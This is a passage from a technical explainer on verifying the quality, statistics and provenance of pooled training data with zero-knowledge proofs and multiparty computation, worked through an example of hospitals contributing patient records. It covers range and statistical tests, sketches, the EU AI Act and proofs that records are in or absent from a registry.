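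A lookup argument is usually better for long lists. It proves that a secret value appears somewhere in a table without revealing where. One simple version reuses the permutation check. Suppose that the public table contains the codes 1 to 4 and that three patients have codes 3, 1 and 3. Hospital B secretly commits to how often each code occurs, which is once, never, twice and never. The auditor then picks a number, say 10, and the circuit compares two products:

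(10 − 3)(10 − 1)(10 − 3) = 441 and (10 − 1)¹(10 − 2)⁰(10 − 3)²(10 − 4)⁰ = 441.

If a patient had code 5, which isn't in the table, no set of counts would make the two sides equal except by a lucky choice of the number. Practical systems use more efficient equations, but they also spread the work of handling the table over many lookups.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), each lookup uses about 14.5 gates (elementary circuit operations), however many entries the table has. The paper's version without lookups has to compare each value with every entry. A lookup can also replace bit decomposition, so hospital B needs only a table of the numbers from 0 to 120 to check its ages.

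### Text and files

For a table of four short fields, the range and category checks already prove the format. They aren't enough if the hospitals also want to train on doctors' notes, or if hospital B committed to a raw file that hasn't yet been split into fields.

A regular expression is a pattern for text, such as "one capital letter followed by two digits", which describes diagnosis codes like E11 (type 2 diabetes). Software turns the pattern into a machine with numbered states. The machine starts in state 0. A capital letter moves it to state 1, the first digit to state 2 and the second digit to state 3, where it accepts. To prove a match, hospital B supplies the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, and the circuit looks up each step in a public table of allowed moves. "E1" fails because it ends in state 2, and "1E1" fails because the table has no move from state 0 for a digit. The pattern also accepts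 codes that nobody has assigned to a disease, and rejecting those requires a lookup in the official list.

Angel and colleagues can prove that a committed text matches a pattern or that it doesn't. Hospital B might use this to show that no note contains anything shaped like a telephone number. The researchers' largest test, on a DNA sequence of 32.3 million characters, took about 30 seconds. It was that fast because the prover could skip characters that didn't matter. To prove that an *a* occurs somewhere before a *b*, for example, the prover needs only two lookups, however long the text is. But it can't skip anything when proving that every character is allowed, and most format checks on training data, including the search for telephone numbers, are of that kind. The researchers' test on a 1,000-character email is probably a better guide to how long these checks would take. Its pattern closely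 followed the text, and the proof took about nine seconds after more than three minutes of one-time preparation.

Londhe and colleagues tested proofs about emails of up to about 6,000 bytes on a laptop. At the largest size, the proofs, which also cover the mail server's signature, took about 15 seconds with one proof system and 33 with another. The time grew roughly in proportion to the email's length, so at the faster rate a megabyte of notes would take about 40 minutes, if the laptop had enough memory.

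Regular expressions can't handle formats that can nest to any depth, such as JSON, a common text format in which a record can contain further records. *DECO* (2019), an early system for proving facts about web data, reduced the computation its proofs needed by leaving most of the parsing (splitting the text into its parts) outside them. This can be risky. If a record gives the age as 62 but also has a note containing the characters "age": 30, a circuit that only searches for the word "age" would let hospital B use either number.

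*Coral* (Angel, Celi and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap for many formats. Ordinary software parses the file into a tree that shows how its parts fit together. The circuit then checks that every branch of the tree follows the format's published grammar and that the tree matches the committed bytes. The software doesn't need to be trusted, because a wrong tree fails the check. The system handles real JSON responses, TOML configuration files and parts of the C programming language. In an article for the browser company Brave, Angel, Celi and colleagues report that the proofs take seconds to make on an ordinary laptop and are smaller than 20 kilobytes. The system doesn't cover HTML, PDF or Python, whose rules are more complicated.

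For language models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup can show that every token is in the vocabulary. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) similarly checks the model's input against public hashes of the numbers that represent each token.

It is harder to prove that the tokens are the ones the tokenizer would have produced. The word "the" might be a single token, but "t" followed by "he" gives the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives an exact test, in which a sequence is correct if turning it into text and tokenizing that text returns the same sequence. A circuit for this test would have to reproduce the tokenizer's rules for merging letters into longer pieces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) points out that common tools apply the highest-priority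 rule wherever it fits in the text. These tools usually split the text at spaces first, though, so a proof could probably handle each word separately.

No one seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof for a tokenizer yet. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove what they call the complete process by which a language model answers, but their proof starts after the text has been converted to tokens.

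### Images

If the hospitals pool X-ray images, the resolution is another count to prove. Hospital B commits to each image as a grid of pixels and proves that the grid has, say, 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. For an ordinary greyscale image, it also proves that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255. Proving the grid's size doesn't prove that the image is sharp, because hospital B could have enlarged a smaller one.

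A camera or scanner can sign an original image, but compressing the image as a JPEG slightly changes the pixels, so the signature no longer matches. *ZK-JPEG* (Dittmer, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proves an image was correctly compressed from a secret, committed original. The proof can also cover edits such as blurring or blacking out part of the image. Hospital B could use it to show that a compressed X-ray comes from a signed original and differs from it only in the compression and a black box over the patient's name.

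### Honest mistakes and dishonest contributors

These checks are good at catching clerical errors, but how many they catch depends on the limits the hospitals choose. Suppose the laboratory value is blood glucose in millimoles per litre. If hospital B mistakenly used milligrams per decilitre, the unit common in the United States, it would enter a value of 6.2 as about 112. This exceeds the limit of 99.9, so the proof would fail. But a healthy patient's 5.0 would become 90, which passes. A limit of 40 would catch nearly every such error, but it would also reject correct readings from a few patients in a diabetic crisis.

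Similarly, range checks can catch some swapped columns but miss others. If hospital B swaps age and diagnosis, a diagnosis code of 217 fails the check because it is an impossible age. If it swaps age and laboratory value after encoding them, the data may still pass, because a laboratory value of 6.2 is encoded as 62, which is a valid age.

A JSON file that is cut off halfway fails to parse because its closing brackets are missing. A plain table that is cut off at the end of a line still parses, so the loss can be detected only by comparing the record count with the expected number.

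The hospitals can publish basic checks like these in advance so that hospital B can run them on its table and correct the units before it commits.

A dishonest hospital can easily satisfy all of these checks, because invented patients pass as long as their entries are plausible and no two rows are identical. Real records also pass if someone has replaced a few diagnoses with other valid codes to poison the data.

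## Proving distribution statistics

A table can pass every format check and still describe the wrong patients. Hospital B's eight ages are all valid, but none is a child's. The other hospitals can only discover this from statistics about the whole column, such as its lowest value or the share of patients in each age group. As with the format checks, hospital B computes these statistics itself and the circuit only verifies them.

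### Means and variances without division

The main obstacle is division. In a finite field, 464 divided by 8 is 58, as it should be, but 430 divided by 7 isn't 61.43. It is whichever whole number gives 430 when multiplied by 7 and wrapped around, and that number is usually enormous. Chang and colleagues therefore let the prover supply the mean and have the circuit check it by multiplication. To keep two decimal places, hospital B writes its mean as a whole number of hundredths, *x*′, and proves that

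*N* · *x*′ ≤ 100 · (sum of ages) < *N* · (*x*′ + 1),

where *N* is the number of patients. With eight patients, a sum of 464 and *x*′ = 5,800, this becomes 46,400 ≤ 46,400 < 46,408.

If hospital B withdrew its 34-year-old, the remaining seven ages would sum to 430, with a mean of 61.428... Hospital B would then claim a mean of 6,142 hundredths, which passes both comparisons because 42,994 ≤ 43,000 < 43,001. A claim of 6,143 would fail the first comparison. Hospital B proves each comparison with a range proof, and it needs only two range proofs however many patients it has.

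The sample variance measures how widely the ages spread around their mean. Its formula is

*s*² = *N*/(*N* − 1) · (*y* − *m*²),

where *m* is the mean and *y* is the mean of the squared ages. Hospital B's squared ages add up to 28,196, so *y* = 3,524.5. Subtracting 58² = 3,364 leaves 160.5, and multiplying by 8/7 gives a variance of about 183.4.

Chang and colleagues prove *m* and *y* first and then check the formula approximately. The rounding can matter. For the seven remaining patients, cutting *m* and *y* to two decimals before the subtraction gives a variance of 105.5 instead of 104.3. The hospitals could avoid this by working with totals, since

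*N*(*N* − 1) · *s*² = *N* · (sum of squares) − (sum of ages)².

For hospital B, the right-hand side is 8 × 28,196 − 464² = 10,272. The hospital claims a variance of 18,342 hundredths, and the circuit checks that 56 × 18,342 ≤ 1,027,200 < 56 × 18,343.

For a million patients aged up to 120, the largest of these products is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, which fits in the field that Chang and colleagues use. With ten million patients it could wrap around, so the hospitals would need a larger field or fewer decimals.

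A few typing errors can distort a mean, so Chang and colleagues also provide a trimmed mean, which averages only the values between 0 and a chosen limit. With a limit of 70, hospital B's trimmed mean is 318/6 = 53.

### Histograms and four standard tests

A histogram counts the records in each of a set of buckets. Hospital B proves its histogram by giving each record a one-hot row and adding up the rows. For the age groups under 20, 20 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 or over, its counts are 0, 1, 3 and 4.

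The hospitals can use these figures in standard statistical tests. Chang and colleagues implement four of them. In these tests, *m* is a mean, σ² is a variance known beforehand, *s*² is a variance computed from the data, and *p*ⱼ is the share of people that a public reference distribution puts in bucket *j*.

| Test | What it compares | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | Two means, with known variances | (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(σ₁²/*N*₁ + σ₂²/*N*₂) ≤ *T* |
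| t-test | Two means, with variances computed from the data | (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂) ≤ *T* |
| F-test | Two variances | *s*₁² / *s*₂² ≤ *T* |
| Pearson's χ² test | A histogram and a reference distribution | Sum over buckets of (countⱼ − *Np*ⱼ)² / (*Np*ⱼ) ≤ *T* |

The limit *T*, or critical value, differs from test to test. Statisticians usually set it so that the test statistic would exceed it only 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

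Suppose hospital A also has eight patients, with a mean age of 49 and a variance of 200. The t-test divides the difference of 9 years by √(183.4/8 + 200/8), which gives 1.30. The limit for samples of this size is about 1.76, so the two hospitals pass. They also pass the F-test, because 200/183.4 is 1.09, below the limit of 3.79. The t-test as written checks for a difference in only one direction. To check both, the hospitals would need to use the absolute difference and a somewhat higher limit.

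Now suppose that the model is meant for a population with a quarter of its people in each of the four age groups. Hospital B should then have about two patients in each, and its χ² value is

(0 − 2)²/2 + (1 − 2)²/2 + (3 − 2)²/2 + (4 − 2)²/2 = 5.

The limit is 7.81, so hospital B passes even though none of its patients are children. With 80 patients in the same proportions, its value would be 50, far above the limit.

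A pass therefore means only that the test found no clear difference. Small datasets pass easily, while a dataset of a million records may fail because of a difference too small to matter. The hospitals should at least combine these tests with a proof that the dataset has a minimum number of records. For some purposes it would be simpler to prove that the mean lies within, for example, three years of the reference, a check that doesn't depend on sample size in the same way.

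Honest datasets also fail sometimes. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital with an honest dataset has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty independent tests, so a long list of tests needs a lower false alarm rate per test.

### Dividing the work between proofs and MPC

The hospitals could run all these tests inside the MPC that trains the model, but this is slow. Most of the work concerns one party's data at a time, and Chang and colleagues designed their system, HOLMES, around this. Hospital B's mean depends only on its own data, so hospital B can compute it alone and prove to the others that the result is correct.

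The saving grows with the number of parties, *t*. Suppose the tests on one dataset take *C* multiplications. Testing all *t* datasets inside the MPC takes *C* · *t* multiplications, and each one needs preparatory data for every party, so the total work grows as *C* · *t*². If every party wants its own tests, the work grows as *C* · *t*³. In HOLMES, each party proves its statistics to every other party in a separate interactive proof. Different pairs can run their proofs at the same time, so the running time grows only as *C* · *t*. For ten parties, these formulas give 10*C* instead of 100*C* or 1,000*C*.

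For a t-test between hospitals A and B, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Each hospital loads its records into the MPC and into the proof system, before it learns the tests.
2. The hospitals reveal their tests, and a short check confirms that each one loaded the same records in both places.
3. Hospitals A and B each prove that they computed their own mean and variance correctly, without revealing either.
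4. The MPC takes these four secret numbers, computes the formula and outputs only "pass" or "fail".

The last step, which Chang and colleagues call the "finishing touches", includes looking up *T* in a table, because the correct threshold for a t-test depends on the secret variances. A test on a single hospital's data does not need MPC.

HOLMES can also test the pooled data. For a χ² test, the MPC adds up the three hospitals' secret histograms and compares the total with the reference. Pooling suits hospitals that specialise. Hospital B treats only adults and would fail an age test if it had enough patients, but its data combined with a children's hospital's might pass. But a pooled test can hide one hospital's bad data among the good data of the others.

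To save time, the parties can test a random sample of the records. They draw the sample with a joint coin toss after everyone has loaded their data.

### Replacing a huge histogram with 200 numbers

Testing columns one at a time can miss an imbalance. A dataset might have the right number of women and the right number of people over 70 but hardly any women over 70. To detect such an imbalance, the hospitals need a histogram with a bucket for every combination of values.

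The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten age groups, two sexes and 500 diagnoses, there are 10,000 buckets. A circuit performs the same operations whatever the data, so for each patient it has to add one to the right bucket and zero to the other 9,999. For 100,000 patients, that means a billion additions. Chang and colleagues had this problem with bank customers, where age, job, marital status and education gave 37,500 buckets. They report that testing the full histogram took about 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day.

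They avoid it with a sketch, a short summary that preserves the distance between the actual counts and the expected ones. The parties randomly assign +1 or −1 to every bucket. Hospital B adds up the bucket signs for all its records, one sign per record. The parties also compute the sum they would expect from the reference distribution and square the difference between the two sums.

In Hospital B's four age groups, the counts differ from the expected ones by −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. With the signs +, +, −, −, the signed sum is −2 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −6, and its square is 36. With the signs +, −, −, +, the sum is 0. A single assignment can be far off, but the average of the squared sums over all sixteen assignments is exactly 10, because the cross terms cancel. Chang and colleagues use *r* = 200 random assignments and find that the average of the 200 squares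 approximates the true value to within a factor of about 1.1. Hospital B then has to prove 200 sums, whether the histogram has four buckets or 37,500.

The circuit still needs a way to find the sign of a record's bucket. Searching a table of random signs would mean touching every bucket again. HOLMES instead computes each sign with the Legendre symbol, which is +1 if a number is a square in the finite field and −1 if it is not. Take the field with 11 elements, where the squares other than zero are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. In the simplest version, the parties pick a secret-looking random key, say 4, and add it to the bucket number. (HOLMES uses a slightly more complicated formula with the same effect.)

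- Bucket 5 gives 4 + 5 = 9, which is 3². Its sign is +1, and hospital B proves this by supplying the root 3.
- Bucket 6 gives 4 + 6 = 10, which isn't a square. But multiplying a non-square by another non-square always gives a square. Since 7 isn't a square either, hospital B multiplies 10 by 7, gets 70, which wraps around to 4, and supplies the root 2. This proves that the sign is −1.

Each sign takes only eight input or multiplication gates. The parties draw the 200 keys by a joint coin toss after loading their data, since a contributor who knew the keys beforehand could look for false records whose signs cancel out. For four attributes with 25 values each, a full histogram would need 390,625 buckets, and the sketch was about 10,000 times faster.

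The sketch approximates a χ² test without the division by *Np*ⱼ, so small groups count for less than in Pearson's test. Suppose that a dataset should contain two patients with a rare disease but has none, and has 20 patients too many in a group that should have 1,000. In Pearson's test, the missing patients contribute 2 to the statistic and the surplus contributes 0.4. Without the division, they contribute 4 and 400. Hospitals that care about a small group should test it separately.

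### How much tampering the tests detect

To find how many altered records it takes to make the tests fail, Chang and colleagues simulated 40,000 values with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, and split them into two halves. They then changed randomly chosen values in one half by 1, a few more at a time, until each test failed. The χ² tests, which sorted the values into 35 buckets, failed once about 5% of the values were altered. The z-test and t-test failed at about 10%, and the F-test at about 13%. The sketched χ² test behaved like the full one. On real telephone call records, the z, t and F thresholds also varied with the random split, because the two halves already differed slightly.

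These percentages depend on the number of records. Adding 1 to a tenth of the values raises the mean by only 0.1, which the test can detect because the mean of 40,000 values varies little by chance. With 400 values, this random variation would be ten times larger, and the z-test would probably miss the tampering until someone had altered nearly every record.

The alterations were also random, whereas a dishonest hospital can choose alterations that leave some statistics unchanged. If hospital B adds ten years to one patient's age and subtracts ten from another's, the mean age doesn't change. If it swaps two patients' diagnoses, every one-column histogram stays the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence about careless errors than about deliberate attacks.

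Chang and colleagues also timed a realistic set of tests on bank marketing data. Two banks with 41,188 records each wanted to predict which customers would buy a financial product. They checked the range of all 21 attributes, compared customers' ages with the national census, tested the balance of age, job, marital status and education together, and compared the average length of their sales calls. The tests took 29.19 seconds for all 82,376 records. The four-attribute test took 22.3 seconds of that and the range checks took 5.4. The means, variances and t-test together took only 0.12 seconds.

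### Inferring the training data from the model

HOLMES checks data before training. A customer who buys a finished model may have no commitment to check against but still want to know whether, for example, half of the people in its training data were women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to find out.

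The first is statistical and uses a technique that attackers developed to extract such facts from models. The auditor trains about a thousand small models on its own data, some with the required share of women and some without. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their first-layer weights, and applies it to the trainer's model. The auditor never sees the training data, but it needs similar data of its own and full access to the model. Training the thousand models took between 50 minutes and about three hours on one graphics processor.

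The classifier did poorly when the required share was 50%, the case that matters most. Duddu and colleagues set it to accept no more than 5% of the models that failed the requirement. On census data, it then recognised every model trained on no women or only women. When the required share was 50%, it accepted 13% of the models that met the requirement, even though they counted any share from 40% to 60% as meeting it. On X-rays of hands, it accepted 53% of the models that met the 50% requirement.

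A dishonest trainer can also fool the classifier by adding a little noise to the first layer and retraining the other layers to restore the model's accuracy. On a dataset of scientific citations, this made the classifier accept every altered model. After the researchers trained the classifier on such altered models, it rejected all of them on the citation dataset but still accepted up to 35% of them on census data for some required shares. Their conclusion that the method is now robust therefore seems too strong.

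Duddu and colleagues' second method is cryptographic. The trainer splits each number in its data into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. Using MPC, the servers check the distribution and then train the model themselves, so the customer knows that the model came from the checked data. This method makes no false acceptances or rejections. The servers exchanged only about 0.01 gigabytes for the check. To train small models, they took 18 to 35 minutes and exchanged between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes.

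The two servers could reconstruct the training data by pooling their shares, so the guarantee depends on Duddu and colleagues' assumption that the servers belong to separate companies that follow the protocol and don't collude. The banks that Zheng and colleagues spoke to would probably not accept this assumption. The trainer and the customer couldn't safely run the same protocol between themselves, because each would hold one share of the one-bit result, and the trainer could turn "fail" into "pass" by flipping its share. Protocols that prevent this exist but are much less efficient.

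The hybrid method runs the classifier first. In one version, trainers rejected by the classifier can appeal and take the cryptographic check. This removes false rejections, but the 5% rate of false acceptances remains. In the other version, the auditor limits false rejections to 5% and runs the cryptographic check on a random sample of the accepted trainers. How many cryptographic checks an appeal system avoids depends on the property. When the property is a 50% share of women in census data, about 87% of honest trainers would have to appeal, so the system would avoid very few checks.

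Two of the researchers, Duddu and Asokan, have since worked on enclaves instead. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) present *PAL\*M* as a successor to *Laminator* (2024). *PAL\*M* covers statistics about the datasets of large language models and adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

Training can also be unbalanced on a balanced dataset, because the trainer might use some records more often than others. In the protocol of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer proves that the records it selected in each pass over the data stayed within a quota for every category. The quotas are upper limits, so the hospitals would guarantee women a minimum share of a fixed number of selections by capping the share of men.

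### Database queries with proofs

Building a new circuit for every statistic is inconvenient, and hospitals can already ask such questions in SQL, the standard language for database queries. An auditor might ask for the number of patients aged 60 or over and the sum of their ages, and hospital B would answer 4 and 274. A zero-knowledge system for SQL translates the query into a circuit and proves that the answer is correct for the committed table. Counts, sums and sums of squares are enough to compute a mean and a variance, and SQL's GROUP BY command produces a histogram.

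Early systems of this kind used interactive proofs. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) produces non-interactive proofs, so hospital B can give every auditor the same one. *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) proves the answers to 17 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. On a database of a million rows, a proof took 55 seconds on average to make and 32 milliseconds to check, and was about 24 kilobytes long. The paper focuses on short proofs and speed, so a hospital would first need to confirm that the proofs also hide its records.

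Companies have begun to sell this technology. According to its documentation, Space and Time's *Proof of SQL* can prove analytical queries over more than a million rows in less than a second with powerful graphics processors, though security audits were still under way. In the setup it describes, the verifier receives the data first and makes the commitment. Hospital B couldn't use this setup because it has to make the commitment itself to keep its records secret. In November 2026 the company launched a version that businesses run on their own servers. *Space and Time Launches AI Data Verification Platform* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists an asset manager and an Indonesian vehicle manufacturer among the first users.

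SQL proofs usually give the auditor an exact answer, whereas HOLMES can keep a mean secret and reveal only whether it passed a test. Exact answers are more useful, but they can expose data about individuals. If the auditor asks for the average age of patients with each diagnosis, and only one patient has a certain disease, the average for that disease is that patient's age.

### Recovering secrets from repeated tests

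A series of pass or fail results can also reveal a secret value. Chang and colleagues describe a medical study in which a dishonest party, who isn't supposed to learn a drug's average effectiveness, asks for a test of whether the mean is close to 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until one passes.

The attacker needs far fewer questions with "at most" tests. Hospital B's mean age, to two decimal places, is one of 12,001 values between 0 and 120. Hospital A asks whether it is at most 60, then at most 30, then at most 45, halving the possibilities each time, and knows the mean after 14 questions.

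Two means can together expose a patient's data. Suppose hospital B proves that the ages of its eight patients total 464 and, after one of them withdraws consent, that the ages of the remaining seven total 402. Anyone can subtract and learn that the patient who left was 62. Similarly, if the three hospitals reveal their joint total, hospitals A and C can subtract their own totals to get hospital B's.

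Chang and colleagues suggest two remedies. The parties can agree on a list of harmless tests, such as whether the mean age is below 150, or they can limit the number of tests. A limit should cover all auditors together, because they could share their answers. Chang and colleagues leave open how to measure the information leaked under either remedy.

Differential privacy provides such a measure. It adds random noise to a result so that the result hardly depends on any one person. The noise has to be about as large as the effect one patient could have on the result. For the mean age of eight patients, that is up to 120/8 = 15 years, which makes the answer useless. For 100,000 patients, it is about 0.001 years, so the noise would hardly affect the answer. Privacy loss still accumulates with every query, so the hospitals also need to limit the total.

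A dishonest hospital could, however, choose noise that makes its result pass. To prevent this, the prover and verifier can generate the noise together. Hospital B commits to a secret random number, hospital A then sends another, and hospital B has to derive the noise from both. This keeps hospital B from choosing the noise and hospital A from predicting it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) builds proofs on committed noise of this sort. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each person adds noise to their own entry before contributing it to a histogram. Before receiving the server's share of the randomness, they have to prove that they know what they committed to.

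### Representative data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems to examine these statistics. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if the individual datasets don't, which fits HOLMES's tests on pooled data. Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so someone still has to decide which tests and limits to use for "sufficiently representative".

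These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The later date would normally apply to a diagnostic model that counts as a medical device. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), the amendments keep the Act's core requirements.

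No EU rule seems to recognise a zero-knowledge proof as evidence of representative data. Developers who follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one had appeared, and it concerns quality management. A developer could still include a proof in its documentation, but would have to persuade the authorities that the proof is relevant.

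Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, does make such proofs more attractive. It allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias if other data won't do. They must use state-of-the-art privacy protection, keep other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A proof lets hospital B show the share of each ethnic group without giving anyone else its records, although lawyers might disagree about whether sending secret shares to an MPC counts as a transfer.

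Regulators may also want more than a proof. Article 74 of the Act gives them access to a high-risk system's training data when their work requires it. If three hospitals train a model under MPC, no single hospital can hand over all the data, so each would have to be ready to open its own commitment to the regulator.

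## Proving membership in an approved corpus

A dataset can pass every statistical test even if hospital B invented the patients. Tan and colleagues leave this problem to trusted data sources, outside authentication or additional proofs. One such proof is a membership proof, which shows that every record in a committed dataset also appears in an approved corpus, a set of records that some authority has accepted and committed to in advance.

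Suppose a national health registry collects records from hospitals, checks them, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the million records it has accepted. Hospital B wants to prove that its eight training records are all in the registry without revealing which eight they are.

### Checking a Merkle path in secret

Opening a record in a Merkle tree normally reveals the record and its position. Hospital B can keep both secret by putting them in the witness and having the circuit recompute the path. For each record, the witness contains the record, the registry's salt, twenty sibling hashes and twenty direction bits. A bit *b* is 0 if the sibling belongs on the right and 1 if it belongs on the left. At each level, the circuit checks that *b*(1 − *b*) = 0, puts the current hash *c* and the sibling *s* in order with

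left = *c* + *b*(*s* − *c*) and right = *s* + *b*(*c* − *s*),

and hashes the two together. In a tree of eight records, the fifth has the bits 0, 0, 1, so anyone who saw the bits would know its position. At the top, the circuit compares the result with the registry's public root.

As in any property proof, the circuit must also check that the same record opens hospital B's own commitment. The registry's records must include the diagnosis, or hospital B could attach any diagnosis to a genuine patient. The auditor should also ask for a proof that no record repeats, because these checks don't stop hospital B from using one registry record eight times.

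At 20 hashes per record, eight records need 160 hashes and 100,000 need two million. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of multiplications per hash in a circuit. Hash functions designed for circuits take a few hundred, so the registry should use one to build its tree.

### One certificate for many records

An accumulator replaces the path with a single number. Sharma traces the idea to Benaloh and de Mare, who compressed a set by repeated exponentiation. Take a registry of three records, represented by the primes 3, 5 and 7, and work modulo 77. The registry publishes

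2^(3·5·7) = 43.

To show that the record with prime 5 is in the set, hospital B supplies 2^(3·7) = 57, and the auditor checks that 57⁵ = 43. One number can also prove that several records are in the set. Hospital B supplies 2⁷ = 51 for the records with primes 3 and 5, and the auditor checks that 51^(3·5) = 43.

Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can compute such a number for records outside the set. Real systems therefore use a modulus with hundreds of digits and need a trusted setup to keep its factors secret. The plain check also reveals the records' primes. Later work by Camenisch and Lysyanskaya added zero-knowledge proofs and a way to insert and delete records.

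Polynomials give a version that fits better with the commitments described so far. In the lookup argument for diagnosis codes, the circuit had to handle the whole table. That is fine for 500 codes but wasteful for a million records when hospital B uses only eight. The registry can do this work once instead. Say that its records have the keys 2, 5, 7 and 9. It publishes a KZG commitment to the polynomial that is zero at exactly those keys:

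*Z*(*X*) = (*X* − 2)(*X* − 5)(*X* − 7)(*X* − 9).

Hospital B holds the records with keys 5 and 9. It commits to *S*(*X*) = (*X* − 5)(*X* − 9) and to the quotient *Q*(*X*) = (*X* − 2)(*X* − 7), and the auditor uses a pairing to check that *Z* = *S* · *Q*. If hospital B used key 6 instead of 5, dividing *Z* by *S* would leave a remainder, so it would have no quotient to commit to. Using key 5 twice would also leave a remainder, so this method rules out repeats too.

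Hospital B can compute a commitment to *Q* without seeing anyone else's records. For each of the hospital's records, the registry gives it a certificate, which is a commitment to *Z* with that record's factor removed. Subtracting the polynomial without the factor *X* − 5 from the one without *X* − 9 leaves 4(*X* − 2)(*X* − 7), which is four times *Q*. Because KZG commitments are additive, the hospital can subtract the corresponding certificates in the same way and divide by 4 to get the commitment to *Q*.

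The proof must still connect *S* to the training data. The auditor picks a random number, say 12, and the circuit computes (12 − 5)(12 − 9) = 21 from the committed records and checks that the result equals *S*(12). This takes about one multiplication per record instead of twenty hashes, though a private version also needs random masks. However, every certificate changes when the registry adds a record.

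A tree can also give compact proofs without a trusted setup. According to Sharma, Curve Trees proves membership in a set of about a trillion elements with a 2.9-kilobyte proof that takes 40 milliseconds to verify. Curve Forests, its successor for batched proofs, makes the proofs about 60% smaller. Neither construction can prove that a record is absent.

### Proving that a record is absent

Hospitals may need such proofs for patients who have withdrawn consent or whose records are reserved for testing the finished model.

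The simplest method is a Merkle tree with sorted entries. If the forbidden keys are 3, 8, 15 and 21, hospital B can prove that key 12 is absent by showing that 8 and 15 are adjacent leaves and that 8 < 12 < 15. The circuit verifies two Merkle paths, checks that their positions differ by one, and makes two comparisons. If each leaf stores a key and its successor, such as (8, 15), the circuit needs only one path and the two comparisons. An extra entry at each end covers keys below 3 and above 21.

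The owner has to sort the list correctly. If the list were ordered 3, 15, 8, 21, key 8 would appear to be absent because it falls between the neighbours 3 and 15. If the hospitals don't trust the owner, it should therefore prove that the list is sorted. With the polynomial method, hospital B instead proves that *Z* isn't zero at its key, so the order doesn't matter.

In *PoT*, Sun and Zhang (2023) propose that a government endorse a committed training set and that copyright owners then ask the trainer whether it contains particular works. They tested the system on 50,000 small photographs. Proofs that 1,000 images were absent took 7,163 hashes and 53 milliseconds to verify. When all 1,000 images were present, the proofs took 246,158 hashes and 17 seconds. These counts suggest a tree with one level for each of the hash's 256 bits, in which the path to an absent image soon reaches an empty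 branch.

However, an early empty branch probably reveals something about the other records. The copyright owner learns that no training image has a hash starting with the bits leading to that branch, and with enough such answers could estimate the dataset's size well.

### Zero-knowledge sets

Micali, Rabin and Kilian designed zero-knowledge sets, in which the owner of a set publishes one short commitment and can later prove whether any given key is in the set. The proof reveals nothing else about the set, not even its size.

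In the construction Sharma explains, every possible key has its own leaf in an imaginary tree with, for example, 128 levels. The owner builds only the paths to its actual records and the nodes beside those paths. Each node is a Pedersen commitment *g*ᵐ*k*ʳ with its own second base *k*. On the real paths, *k* is a power of a public element *h*, so the owner can't change what the node contains. In the nodes beside the paths, *k* is a power of *g* that the owner knows, which gives the owner a trapdoor.

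Suppose *k* = *g*³ and exponents wrap around at 11. A commitment to 4 with *r* = 2 is *g*^(4 + 3·2) = *g*¹⁰. The owner can also open it as 7 with *r* = 1, because 7 + 3·1 also equals 10.

To prove that a key is absent, the owner follows the real path to one of these trapdoor nodes. Below it, the owner makes up a path to the key's leaf, marks the leaf as empty, and opens the trapdoor node to match. The auditor always sees 128 nodes and can't tell where the real path ended. For a key that is present, every node on the path is binding, so the owner can't prove that the leaf is empty.

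A proof of presence must also show that every base on the path is a power of *h*. Otherwise, the owner could use a trapdoor to "prove" that any record belongs to its set. Sharma's list of the auditor's checks omits this one.

### A bank, a trainer and an auditor

Sharma's master's thesis at Delft combines zero-knowledge sets with a proof of training to help the bank that suspects a company of using its customers' records. The GDPR requires the bank to account for its data but also limits the purposes for which it can disclose them, so it can't simply hand them to an auditor. The protocol runs as follows:

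1. The bank makes a KZG commitment to each customer's record, which serves as the record's key. It puts all the keys in a zero-knowledge set and publishes the set's root.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to each row and each column of its own table before it starts training.
3. The trainer proves that it carried out each training step correctly on the committed columns.
4. The bank reads the trainer's row commitments and proves, for each one, that it is or isn't in the bank's set.
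5. The auditor checks both sets of proofs and learns which training rows came from the bank, but not what they contain.

Here a match is evidence of misuse. The hospitals could use the same protocol with the registry in place of the bank, in which case a missing match would be the problem.

The bank must publish its set before the trainer publishes its row commitments. Otherwise, the bank could copy those commitments into its set and accuse an innocent trainer without having seen the records.

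The training proof covers linear and logistic regression, two simple models that give each column a weight. A training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a batch of records. The adjustment to column *j*'s weight is proportional to

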